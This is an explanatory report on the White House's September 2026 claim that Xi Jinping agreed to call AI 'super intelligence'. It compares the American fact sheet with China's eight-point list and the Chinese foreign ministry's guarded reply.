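# The White House claim that Xi Jinping agreed to call AI "super intelligence"

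## What happened and who was involved

On the night of Friday 25 September 2026, hours after the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, finished a three-day state visit to Washington, the White House published its summary of the results, *Fact Sheet* (2026). Besides items on tariffs, coal and Iran, it said that Xi and President Donald Trump had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The summary went online at 11:29 pm in Washington, late on Saturday morning in Beijing. China's foreign ministry had replied by that evening. *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), a report from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, is time-stamped about eight hours after the White House summary. The ministry's spokesperson said that China respects the American choice of term, and neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had agreed to adopt it. China's own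 list of the visit's results uses "AI" throughout.

Artificial intelligence (AI) usually refers to computer systems that do work for which people need intelligence, such as translating a text, recognising a face or writing software. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean an intellect far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. The new American label covers everything the US government used to call AI, but it sounds the same as the researchers' word for something much more powerful. This report therefore uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) for the government's label and "superintelligence" for the researchers' idea, except in quotations, which keep their original spelling.

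The episode raises three questions. Did Xi agree to the name, as the White House claims? Does the name cover AI as it already exists, or only some more powerful sort? Has the name changed anything in law, in diplomacy or in what people call the technology? The answers are partly independent of each other. Trump signed an executive order on 29 September to replace the old term with the new one, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on that order, so the US government would have had reason to use the name whatever Xi thought of it.

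### Four meetings in thirteen months

The Washington meeting was the third in person between Trump and Xi since Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) from the South Korean news agency Yonhap. It was also the second of their three meetings in 2026, which is why some reports number it differently.

The series began in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, during a trade fight. China had answered Trump's tariffs with tariffs of its own, and Trump eased up after China cut off supplies of minerals needed for advanced manufacturing, according to Associated Press' *Takeaways from Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The Busan meeting was meant to calm the fight, and a one-year truce took effect in November. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi's Photo-Op Summit*, by the think tank's Asia fellow David Sacks,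 sets out the terms. The United States lowered tariffs on Chinese goods. China promised to restore American access to rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics), buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year, and crack down on exports of chemicals that traffickers use to make fentanyl.

Trump then visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes this as the first visit to China by an American president in nine years. The visit was meant to make the truce more lasting. The two governments chartered two standing bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. They also described the relationship they wanted as one of "constructive" and "strategic" stability, a phrase that reappears in the September documents.

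Xi's return visit, from 23 to 25 September, was his first state visit to the United States in 11 years, as he noted in remarks reported by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). Trump hoped that China would use its influence with Iran, and Xi wanted the United States to halt arms sales to Taiwan, the self-governed island that China claims; trade friction and AI safeguards were also on the agenda, according to WPLG's *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with China's Xi Jinping as summit begins* (2026). The main talks took place on Thursday 24 September. On Friday, the two leaders and their wives drank tea at the White House and toured the National Archives, ending the summit. Hunnicutt and Brunnstrom (2026) judged it heavy on symbolism and light on substance in *Trump, Xi wrap up summit with tea and tour of US archives*.

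Much of the work on AI came before Xi arrived. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, and Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent concentrated on setting up a line of communication between the governments for AI incidents. Berkowitz's short account of the preparations does not mention the name "super intelligence". This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the name being Trump's own concern rather than something the negotiating teams had spent time on.

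The fourth meeting took place on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and lasted about an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) presents it as an attempt to keep a fragile rapprochement going despite new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026). The two presidents also met Vladimir Putin of Russia that day, and *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported this as a first. The Shenzhen meeting gave Trump and Xi a chance to repeat their supposed agreement on the name "super intelligence" in person, or to let it drop. They expect to meet again in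 December at the Miami summit of the G20, the group of large economies.

Analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) think Trump gained little from the year's three summits while Xi strengthened his position on the world stage. Someone who takes that view might see Xi's agreement to the name "super intelligence", if he gave it, as a courtesy that conceded little, or equally as a small success for a White House that had few larger ones to show.

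### What else came out of the Washington visit

AI was a small part of a modest set of results. The Associated Press judged the biggest policy announcement to be a two-month extension of the trade truce, to 10 January 2027. The governments also agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and put the Board of Trade into operation. They agreed that Iran should not have a nuclear weapon and that nobody may charge tolls on international waterways. Rao (2026), in *Trump and Xi conclude Washington visit that was short on substance*, also reports that China pledged more student visas and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo.

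The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to open the incident channel. Neither step limits what either country may build. The Council on Foreign Relations concluded that the summit brought no breakthrough on AI and that the only clear winner was Zoo Atlanta. Analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), a discussion among China specialists, counts the AI dialogue among the visit's advances, with Taiwan and technology competition still unresolved.

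### Why the two governments' accounts differ

After leaders meet, each government normally issues a readout, its own account of what they discussed and settled. The other side need not have approved a word of it. A White House fact sheet is a close relative of the readout, a list of results that the president's staff write largely for the American public; the one of 25 September opens under the heading "Delivering for Americans". (From here on, "the fact sheet" means that document.)

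For a joint statement, diplomats from both sides negotiate the wording, the leaders sign or endorse it, and both governments publish the same text. Each government can then hold the other to it politically, though not in court. A treaty also binds the states under international law and, in the United States, needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

Two governments can publish different accounts of the same meeting without inventing anything, because each includes what its own audience will welcome and leaves out what is awkward or unfinished. After the Beijing summit in May, China's commerce ministry announced that the countries would cut tariffs on certain products, but the White House release did not mention tariffs (Fortune, 2026). Fox News pointed to a larger gap in the White House readout of the same visit, which left out Taiwan, the central subject of China's account.

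A readout can also attribute to the other side a position it has not expressed. During the September visit, China published a statement in which Xi hoped the United States would "adhere to the correct position" of opposing Taiwan's independence. The wording implied that the United States already held that position, but American officials maintained that their policy had not changed. Taiwan's foreign ministry accused China of "distorting" the facts, the Associated Press reported. The White House may similarly have described China as accepting an American position when it claimed that Xi had agreed to the name. The Taiwan statement at least shows that neither government waited for the other's approval before publishing.

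The Washington visit seems to have ended without a joint text. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis compares two separate documents and mentions no common one. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), which covers the foreign ministry's answers to questions about the name, refers to the American document as "the U.S. readout", which suggests that it was not a shared text. More documents were due after the visit. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, promised details of the trade arrangements for the following Monday, and the two militaries still had to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. As officials described them, neither concerned what to call AI.

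China's counterpart to the fact sheet is a list of eight points, published in English in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh point. The table compares some of the list's contents with those of the fact sheet, as Yonhap and the Council on Foreign Relations report them.

| Subject | The fact sheet (United States) | The eight-point list (China) |
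|---|---|---|
| The relationship as a whole | Constructive, with strategic stability, on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" | The same phrase |
| Iran | Can never have a nuclear weapon | Should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons |
| Tariffs | Better treatment for $30 billion of nonsensitive goods each way | A reciprocal reduction covering $30 billion |
| Coal | China plans to import at least 10 million tonnes in 2027 and again in 2028 | No mention |
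| Board of Investment | In operation | No mention by name |
| Rare earths | Work continues on American concerns about shortages | No mention |
| Dialogue and incident channel | Agreed, under the name SI | Agreed, under the name AI |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No mention |

The absence of the name "super intelligence" from the Chinese list proves little by itself. The list also omits coal, which doesn't mean China refused to buy any. Chinese officials may have thought the coal purchases too minor to list, preferred not to advertise them, or regarded them as a plan rather than a commitment. Any of these reasons could also explain why the name is missing.

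The first row is more telling because it shows a phrase the two governments had agreed on for their relationship. Both printed it almost word for word in documents they issued separately, and Xi said it over tea. The AI items in the two documents also match closely, except for the name. This suggests that the delegations shared some wording, even though they published no joint statement, and that the name was not part of it.

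Outsiders can't check a promise to buy coal in 2027 until that year, but a government that has agreed to use a word can start with the next document it publishes. The English version of China's list, time-stamped 18:16 in Beijing, came out nearly seven hours after the fact sheet and refers to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

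## What Trump and the White House said

Ten days before Xi arrived in Washington, Trump was still calling the technology AI. On 13 September, at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. A day earlier Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had said that it should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly agreed. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted that some guardrails were possible but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for bringing up "things that won't happen".

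Trump publicly sought another name for AI in the days before his speech to the United Nations. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reports that he posted several polls on Truth Social, his social network, asking followers how to rename AI, and that "superior intelligence" won at least one. He also called for an "AI Force". By Monday 21 September he was saying "super intelligence". *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (Raw Story, 2026) reports that he promoted AI under that name while insisting that robots would not attack humans any time soon. It is unclear why he preferred "super" to the winning "superior".

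### The UN speech and Trump's reasons

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the word "artificial" makes AI "sound fake and it is not fake". He said all US documents would therefore change to the "much more accurate" term "super intelligence", "and hopefully the world's" would too.

Trump's first reason is that people hear "artificial" as "imitation", as in artificial leather, rather than "made by people", as in an artificial lake. That is a fair point about English, but it doesn't justify "super", since "machine intelligence" would avoid the suggestion of fakery just as well. His second reason, accuracy, would have to justify "super", and he offered little to support it. The word implies a comparison, but he didn't say whether he was comparing the technology with people, with older software or with nothing in particular.

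Walker of Axios could not tell whether Trump meant the researchers' idea of superintelligence, and the White House did not immediately respond when Axios asked. Trump's phrasing suggests that he was only swapping one word for another. He told the assembly that documents would use "super" "as opposed to artificial", and he described the technology in the present tense, as something "actually amazing". He continued to use "AI" and "artificial intelligence" in the same speech, with no apparent difference in meaning. If he had been announcing a new and more powerful category of machine, he would have needed to say which systems belonged to it.

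Trump introduced the new name while arguing against regulation. He told the assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" artificial intelligence. He likened warnings that AI could kill everyone to warnings about climate change, which he called a hoax, and predicted that the technology would be bigger than the industrial revolution. But he added that "we have to be careful". *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) gives equal prominence to the change in US documents and to Trump's vow to encourage the technology rather than restrain it.

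Trump may also have had a political motive for wanting a more flattering name. He wants the industry to grow, and AI had become an election-year issue. Superville and Tang describe Americans of both parties raising alarms about data centres, which take up farmland and water and raise electricity bills. Walker also mentions fears about jobs, and reports that advisers had warned Trump that public distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the November midterm elections. The idea that a new name might ease this distrust is an inference from the timing, since the reasons Trump gave were about the words themselves.

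On the eve of a visit by Xi, whose country is America's main rival in AI, Trump expressed hope that the rest of the world would adopt the name. Xi's acceptance would have been a striking early sign that other countries were doing so, and Trump could have welcomed it without agreeing to any shared rules or common control of AI. The White House therefore had good reason to want Xi to agree, which is also a reason to look closely at its claim that he did.

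### What Trump said about Xi's consent

On the morning of Thursday 24 September, before the main talks, Trump posted that SI would be "a big topic of discussion" with Xi but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026) quotes the post without explaining what "it" was. Given his remarks in Ireland, Trump probably meant the American lead, or the lack of limits on the technology. Nothing in the post suggests that he planned to ask Xi about the name, which he used as if it were already settled.

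Trump described Xi's reaction in a post the next morning. He wrote that Xi "seemed to like calling the poorly and inaccurately named Artificial Intelligence" by what Trump considered a "far more accurate and important name". He said Xi had reacted "like almost everyone else" and added, "Everyone last night agreed, also." Webindia123's *Trump says Xi agreed to his "Super Intelligence" rebranding of AI* (2026) carries a report on the post that the Indian news agency ANI published by about 10:30 am Washington time.

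"Last night" was the night of the state dinner. The guests included Jeff Bezos of Amazon, and Musk sat at the main table with the two presidents, according to an Al Jazeera report reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026). So the "everyone" who agreed was probably the dinner guests, many of whom had reasons to be polite to the host. Trump doesn't say whether Xi gave his opinion at dinner or in the talks that morning.

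The wording is weaker than an agreement in two ways. First, "seemed" makes this Trump's impression, presumably formed with an interpreter's help. Second, someone can like a name without agreeing to use it. Trump did use the verb "agreed", but about the people at dinner. The "also" at the end may mean that he counted Xi among those who had agreed, or only that he was adding another group that liked the name.

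In ANI's short news item, the post says "seemed to like", the text above it says that Xi "seemed to agree", and the headline has Trump saying that Xi "agreed". The claim gets stronger each time, but the item adds no new information about Xi.

Trump's post is decent evidence that Xi reacted pleasantly, or at least did not object, and some evidence that Xi had not made a clear commitment by Friday morning. Three days earlier, Trump had told the UN that he hoped the whole world would change its documents, and he rarely undersells a success. If Xi had plainly said yes before he posted, Trump had every reason to write so. The sentence about Xi is ungrammatical, however, so Trump may have written it quickly and not chosen his words carefully.

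At a press briefing on Friday about the summit's results, American officials consistently said "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Trump signed the order that made the change official four days later. The report is short and unsigned, and it neither names the officials nor quotes them on whether Xi had agreed. It is useful mainly as a sign of how quickly the president's staff adopted the name. Al Jazeera interviewed the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, the same day and reported that he discussed channels of communication on "AI", but the reporter may have chosen that word.

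### What the fact sheet claims

The White House published the fact sheet about thirteen hours after ANI reported Trump's post. Its title, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*, which also mentions a "historic state visit", presents the results as Trump's achievement. The fact sheet said Xi "agreed" to the term, whereas Trump's post had said he "seemed to like" it.

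News reports paraphrase the sentence about the name, and the paraphrases differ slightly on who agreed. Several reports, including *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), quote the neighbouring sentences about the dialogue word for word.

| Report | Who agreed | What they agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News | The two leaders | Use "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" to describe the technology |
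| Yonhap | Trump and Xi | Use "super intelligence" rather than AI |
| Stan | Both leaders | Call the technology "super intelligence" rather than artificial intelligence |
| Berkowitz | The two sides | Refer to AI as "super intelligence" or "SI" |

If the fact sheet means that the two leaders personally agreed to the name, it may describe only a moment in a conversation, whereas an agreement between the two countries would imply that Chinese ministries had adopted the name too. Three of the four paraphrases point to the leaders. For the dialogue and the incident channel, the White House named the countries instead, writing that "the two countries" established the dialogue and that "the United States and China" agreed to set up the channel. This would fit the leaders having discussed the name themselves while their officials negotiated the dialogue.

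But paraphrases are weak evidence of whether the presidents or their countries agreed to the name. Yonhap's report opens by saying that Trump and Xi agreed to establish the incident channel, but the fact sheet's sentence, which it quotes further down, attributes this to the two countries. The journalist could have made the same substitution when reporting the name.

The four reports agree that the term describes AI as a whole. Later items in the fact sheet support this reading. The White House wrote that the dialogue would cover "risks and benefits related to SI" and that the channel would serve for "SI incidents". Governments need a line for incidents because existing systems can cause them. If SI meant only a future machine far beyond human ability, the channel would have no use yet. The fact sheet doesn't define an incident, as Stan notes, which leaves the channel's scope vague, but the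 missing definition hardly suggests that today's systems are excluded.

All of the paraphrases leave out whether Xi agreed to use the name in China's own documents or only in talks with Americans, when he would start, and what the Chinese term would be. As described, the promise is so vague that almost any friendly remark by Xi could count as agreement, and it would be hard to show that a later Chinese document broke it.

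The heading "Delivering for Americans" could suggest that the items beneath it are American achievements rather than joint commitments. The White House's fact sheet on the Beijing summit in May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), gives an idea of how such headings work. It opens with a capitalised label, "Contributing to peace and prosperity", followed by a sentence saying that the visit's results will improve confidence "for businesses and consumers around the world". The first bullet point after that is the agreement on a constructive relationship of strategic stability.

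Like the May document, the September document opens with a capitalised label and a sentence about the visit, in this case about the Trumps hosting Xi and his wife, Peng Liyuan. Yonhap's quotes from it include a phrase about businesses and consumers and an item on strategic stability, both almost the same as in the May document. The general diplomatic results are therefore probably listed under "Delivering for Americans", and the naming item may well be among them, though the resemblance between the two documents doesn't settle it. Either way, the heading doesn't show whether an item was agreed or announced unilaterally, since the May label was just as broad and the bullet points under it included things that both leaders had accepted.

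The fact sheet is more formal than Trump's post, and staff presumably checked it. By publishing it, the White House also risked being contradicted by Beijing the next day, which suggests that its staff believed Xi had said something that could be taken as agreement. But the fact sheet may not be independent of the post, because whoever wrote the naming item may have relied on what Trump had told them or posted that morning. Neither text gives Xi's words, where he spoke them, or who else heard him.

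The change from "seemed to like" to "agreed" in one day has a few possible explanations. Xi may have been more definite on Friday, when the two men met again for tea and the tour of the National Archives. Officials may have heard something on Thursday that Trump's post understated. Or the White House may have presented the president's impression as a result because fact sheets list results. The last explanation requires the fewest unreported events, and ANI's headline shows how easily the wording can change this way. But only the American side has described Xi's reaction to the name, so the first two remain possible.

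The administration wanted a common name for AI but not common rules. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X after the summit that the United States was committed to "diplomacy and dialogue on super intelligence". He added that this "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control", Stan reports. Kratsios was repeating Trump's UN message, which had also used the name and rejected global governance.

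### Trump's later remarks

Trump mentioned Xi again when he announced that the name had officially changed. *The Man Who Renames Everything* (Mary L. Trump, 2026), by his niece, a persistent critic, quotes the announcement without dating it. Trump said that the change had become official "today" and that he had been with Xi "a few days ago". Both remarks fit 29 September, the day he signed the naming order.

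In this version, "the biggest, the smartest, the greatest people anywhere in the world" had changed the name. Trump added that Xi had called them the smartest people in the world at what they do. He did not say in that passage that Xi had agreed to the name, though it would have been natural to mention it there, only days after the White House had told the public that Xi had agreed. Trump was speaking off the cuff, moving from one boast to another, and may have left out something true. But it is also possible that he remembered a compliment about American technologists better than anything else from the visit.

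Trump's tone hardened on Thursday 8 October, when he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence", instead of the "highly accepted new and more accurate term", to be "THE ENEMY!" De La Garza (2026), in *Trump declares new 'enemy' of the White House*, reports that he offered no further explanation. Read literally, the post covers the Chinese officials who had published the eight-point list less than two weeks earlier, though there is no sign that Trump had them in mind. His claim that the term is "highly accepted" had some support in the US. Salon's *Tech leaders embrace Trump's "super intelligence" as he calls critics "the enemy"* (2026) reported the same day that people in the industry were adopting it. The threat had little legal force, because the naming order binds only government agencies and the courts limit how far a president can press companies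 and the media, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'*.

Seven weeks later, on 28 November, Trump (2026) complained on Truth Social that Fox News and The Wall Street Journal, which are usually sympathetic to him, "go out of their way" to say artificial intelligence. He wrote that "that's OK", because the better name "will always win out", and repeated his old argument in a shorter form: "It's SUPER, not Artificial!" He did not mention Xi or China, although he had met Xi in Shenzhen nine days earlier and an agreement from Xi to use the name would have supported his complaint.

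The next day, *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that he had taken a firmer position. That fits poorly with his "that's OK" the day before. If Trump did say "mandatory", he may have been describing the rule that already applied to federal agencies.

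## What the Chinese government said

The Chinese sources for Xi's reaction to the name "super intelligence" are limited to three texts: the official account of the talks on 24 September, the eight-point list of results, and the foreign ministry's answer to a question about the name on 26 September. All three use *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, and none mentions an agreement to use another name, though some are better evidence than others.

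### Xi's remarks at the talks

Xinhua published its Chinese account of Thursday morning's talks at 4:11 that afternoon, Washington time. In *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈*, Li and Yan (2026) report Xi as saying that China and the United States are both major AI countries and that they compete but have even more room to cooperate. He said each should use its own strengths instead of guarding against the other. He proposed continuing the dialogue on risks and benefits and working together against misuse, and said that people must keep control of the technology. The three sentences on AI use *rengong zhineng* ("artificial intelligence") five times.

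The Xinhua article is a summary, not a transcript, so it can't show which word either man used or whether Xi ignored Trump's new name. In the article Trump says *rengong zhineng* too, in a remark about AI and the future of humanity, although he had posted about "SI" that morning. He may have slipped back into "AI", as he did at the UN, or Xinhua may have replaced his word with the standard Chinese one.

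It also came out on Thursday afternoon, before the state dinner. Trump's post about Xi's reaction mentions what people said "last night", and Xinhua could not yet have reported any praise Xi gave the name at the dinner or over tea on Friday. A longer English article, Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026), covers the dinner and still uses "AI" when reporting what both presidents said about the technology. Xinhua released it on Saturday morning in Beijing, almost three hours before the fact sheet appeared, so it was not a response to the White House's claim.

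Trump's main objection to the old name is much weaker in Chinese. *Rengong* means made or done by people, and Chinese speakers use it for an artificial lake but use *renzao* for artificial leather. A Chinese official would have little reason to think *rengong zhineng* sounds fake, so Xi would have needed another reason to change it.

### The eight-point list

Xinhua published the Chinese original of the list, *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), online at 3:53 pm Beijing time on Saturday 26 September, more than two hours before the English version. Its title means roughly "China and the United States reach eight points of outcomes and consensus". Topics include the overall relationship, Iran, trade, the memory of the two countries' alliance in the Second World War and, in point eight, the two pandas. An unnumbered closing line adds the military memorandum and the search for the remains of Americans missing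 in China.

In point seven, the two sides agree to set up a China-US AI dialogue on AI-related risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House made the same three statements in the same order, with "SI" wherever the Chinese text has *rengong zhineng*. The only other difference is a slight one in the timing of the next exchange, which is due "by November" in the American version, as Stan reports, and in November in the Chinese one.

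None of the eight points mentions a change of name. The list includes the pandas and the wartime alliance, so officials probably didn't omit the name change for being too minor. Chinese readers therefore read about the AI results under the old name. The business news outlet Caixin reported the list 13 minutes after Xinhua and put the incident channel in its headline, *中美达成八点成果共识 同意建立人工智能事件的沟通渠道* (Caixin, 2026).

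### Whether Beijing had seen the American text

According to its time stamp, the White House fact sheet went online almost four and a half hours before the Chinese list. Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能* (2026) had reported the claim in Chinese by 2:45 pm. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), a reposted news report, says Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's statements. Chinese officials very probably knew about the claim when they released a list that used their own term.

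But they may have written the list earlier. Xinhua datelined it "Washington, 25 September", and the fact sheet came out at 11:29 p.m. Washington time that day. If the dateline is exact, someone finished the Chinese text before the fact sheet came out or within the next 31 minutes. But datelines are not always exact, and Xinhua may simply have used the date of Xi's last day in the city.

If the list was ready first, officials had four hours to change one term in three places. That may not have been enough time to get approval for a politically delicate change on the day Xi was travelling home. This explanation is less convincing later in the day. The English version of the list that evening still used "AI", as did the foreign ministry's answer, and by then Beijing was knowingly keeping its own term.

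### How often the two documents differ

The name would be less informative if the two governments disagreed about everything. The table adds some subjects to those compared earlier. Its account of the American side comes mostly from *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026), an Associated Press report.

| Subject | The fact sheet | The eight-point list |
|---|---|---|
| Tolls on international waterways | Nobody may charge them | The same |
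| APEC and G20 summits | The leaders will meet at both | They intend to attend, and each country supports the other as host |
| Fentanyl | Welcomes Chinese export controls on two more precursor chemicals and notes recent arrests | Dozens of arrests in joint cases, but no mention of the new controls |
| Next AI meeting | By November | In November |

Most of the differences between the documents are omissions. Only the White House mentions coal, rare earths and the new controls on fentanyl ingredients, all of which concern things Washington wants from China. Wu describes the Chinese statement as a single page with few details, which would explain many of the gaps.

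The AI items differ in wording instead. The closest parallel is the item on Iran's nuclear programme, where Chinese officials seem to have agreed with the general aim but kept to milder wording. They may have done the same with AI, accepting the dialogue without the American term "super intelligence".

### The unconfirmed $17 billion

After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the White House announced that China would buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year until 2028. China promised better access to its market but gave no amount, according to *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit*, an NPR comparison carried by Michigan Public. The White House also said that China would renew the listings of more than 400 American beef plants, but China agreed only to resume licences, without saying how many. China confirmed an order for 200 Boeing aircraft and added that the United States would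 guarantee engines and parts, which the White House had not mentioned.

Gabriel Wildau, a China analyst at the advisory firm Teneo, told NPR that such inconsistencies were minor. He thought China wanted to be seen buying American food because it needed the food, rather than committing to an arbitrary volume or value.

The missing number looked more important by September, when Bessent said on the day Xi arrived that China was meeting its soybean target but lagging on the $17 billion of other farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). China's failure to confirm an American claim is a reason not to rely on the claim in full, though it evidently doesn't mean that the White House made it up.

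The comparison with the farm purchases weakens the White House's claim in one respect. Buying $17 billion of food is expensive and depends on demand, so a government may want to do it without promising to. Using a different word takes little effort, so if Xi had agreed to the name, Chinese officials would have had less reason to hold back about it than about the purchases.

### The foreign ministry's answer

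The ministry answered by about 6:20 pm on Saturday, minutes after the English list came out. *美方用“超级智能”代替“人工智能”，外交部回应* (Zhao, 2026), a report from the state broadcaster CCTV, gives the whole exchange. A reporter said the American side had used *chaoji zhineng* ("super intelligence") in place of *rengong zhineng* ("artificial intelligence") when presenting the results of the visit, and asked for China's comment. The reporter did not ask whether Xi had agreed to this, which made it easier for the ministry to leave that question unanswered.

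*中國外交部：尊重美方“超級智能”提法* (2026), from the Hong Kong news agency HKCNA, reports that the ministry put the answer on its website. Officials therefore had a chance to choose the words. They could also know what had happened on Thursday, because Foreign Minister Wang Yi attended the talks. The three-sentence answer uses *rengong zhineng* three times, and "super intelligence" occurs only in the question.

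The spokesperson first said that the two presidents had discussed AI in depth. This confirms that they talked about AI, but not that they talked about what to call it. The spokesperson then said that China "attaches importance to" the American position on how to express "artificial intelligence". The Chinese verb, *zhongshi*, means to take something seriously, which a government can do whether or not it agrees.

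China also "respects" the American *tifa*. In everyday Chinese, the word means a way of putting something. In official Chinese, it means a set phrase that leaders have chosen to express a political position. Officials and state media repeat the phrase exactly, and experienced readers watch for changes because a new phrase can signal a new policy. One example is "constructive strategic stability", the description of the relationship that Trump and Xi agreed on in May. The ministry called "super intelligence" the American side's *tifa*, treating it as another government's political language, which China can respect without using.

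According to *Gung-Ho Diplomacy* (Farquharson, 2026), a CCTV blog commenting on the summit explained that "respect" in the new formula for the relationship means respecting each other's social systems, development paths and core interests. Respect in this sense means living with differences, since China doesn't intend to adopt the American social system.

The ministry ended its answer by saying that AI technology keeps developing and that all parties can, in light of the latest situation, communicate more, discuss in depth and "seek consensus". The title of the eight-point list, from a few hours earlier, uses the same Chinese word for consensus, *gongshi*, to refer to what the two countries had already settled. The ministry didn't specify what the consensus still to be sought would be about, and it could be AI policy in general. But if it includes the name, which the reporter had asked about,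 the ministry was politely saying that there was no agreement on it yet.

Xinhua translated the answer for its foreign readers that night. The versions differ from the original and from each other.

| Version | What China respects | Who can seek consensus | In light of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese original | The American *tifa* | All parties | The latest situation |
| English | The American "choice of the term" | "Parties" | How the process "may evolve" |
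| Russian | The formulation the Americans use | The parties | The latest changes |
| Arabic | The American choice of term | The two parties | How the process may evolve |

Xinhua's English version makes the name sound more like a matter of taste, since "choice of the term" lacks the political sense of *tifa*. It also makes any consensus sound more distant, because it makes discussion depend on how AI may develop, whereas the Chinese text invites discussion based on the current situation. The Russian in Xinhua's *Китай уважает выбор США в вопросе о том, какой термин использовать* (2026) is closer to the original, as is ChinaTechNews's unofficial English translation, which has "respects the U.S. formulation".

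Xinhua's *متحدث* (2026) follows the English but uses an Arabic grammatical form that can only mean two parties. The ministry's original Chinese said *gefang*, "all parties", although the eight-point list regularly uses *shuangfang*, "both sides", for China and the United States. The Chinese wording allows other countries a say, so the ministry may not have regarded the name as something for Trump and Xi to decide between themselves. China does not adopt the name in any of the four languages, and the English word "choice" makes it especially clear that the decision was American.

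### Three readings of "agreed"

Xi could have adopted the name for both governments, accepted that the Americans would use it, or simply been polite about it.

The White House's wording supports the case that Xi agreed to adopt the term. According to both Sputnik's Chinese summary of the fact sheet and a Korean one by Moon (2026), *美·中 "AI 대신 '슈퍼지능(SI)' 용어 사용…국제 수로 통행료 부과 안 돼*, the two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" for the "relevant" new technologies, which goes further than tolerating the name. Beijing also had a chance to deny this public claim about its own president and did not. Even if Xi agreed informally, Chinese official language would not have changed overnight, because *rengong zhineng* ("artificial intelligence") is an established term, and ministries and state media would need instructions from above before dropping it.

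Chinese officials did adopt some American wording that weekend. According to Farquharson, the phrase "respect, fairness and reciprocity", which both governments printed, was an American addition to the formula for the relationship. The CCTV blog then gave each word a meaning that suited Beijing, as the Chinese government does when it has adopted a phrase. Negotiators had probably settled that phrase in advance, so Chinese officials may have had more time to consider it than "super intelligence". But the ministry could have confirmed an agreement without new terminology by writing "both sides agreed", as the list does four times. Instead, it attributed both the position and the wording to the Americans.

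China had reason not to deny the claim even if Xi had agreed to nothing. He had just landed in Beijing after a visit to which both governments had given great attention. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Wu that personal diplomacy between the two leaders is important. A flat denial would have embarrassed Trump over a word. By using the word "respects," the ministry avoided both contradicting him and making a commitment.

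The ministry's answer fits best with the idea that Xi accepted the name for American use. He would have conceded nothing, because the US government can call the technology whatever it likes. This would also explain why officials agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel with two names each and apparently saw no need to settle on one. At least one Chinese scholar has treated the change as an American matter. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Jiang Yuhao argued in a Chinese policy journal that changing administrative terminology does nothing about AI's weak effect on productivity outside the technology sector. But one academic's view is not evidence of what Xi said. The ministry's answer is also limited as evidence, because it gives China's attitude on Saturday evening, which officials may have worked out only after reading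 the fact sheet.

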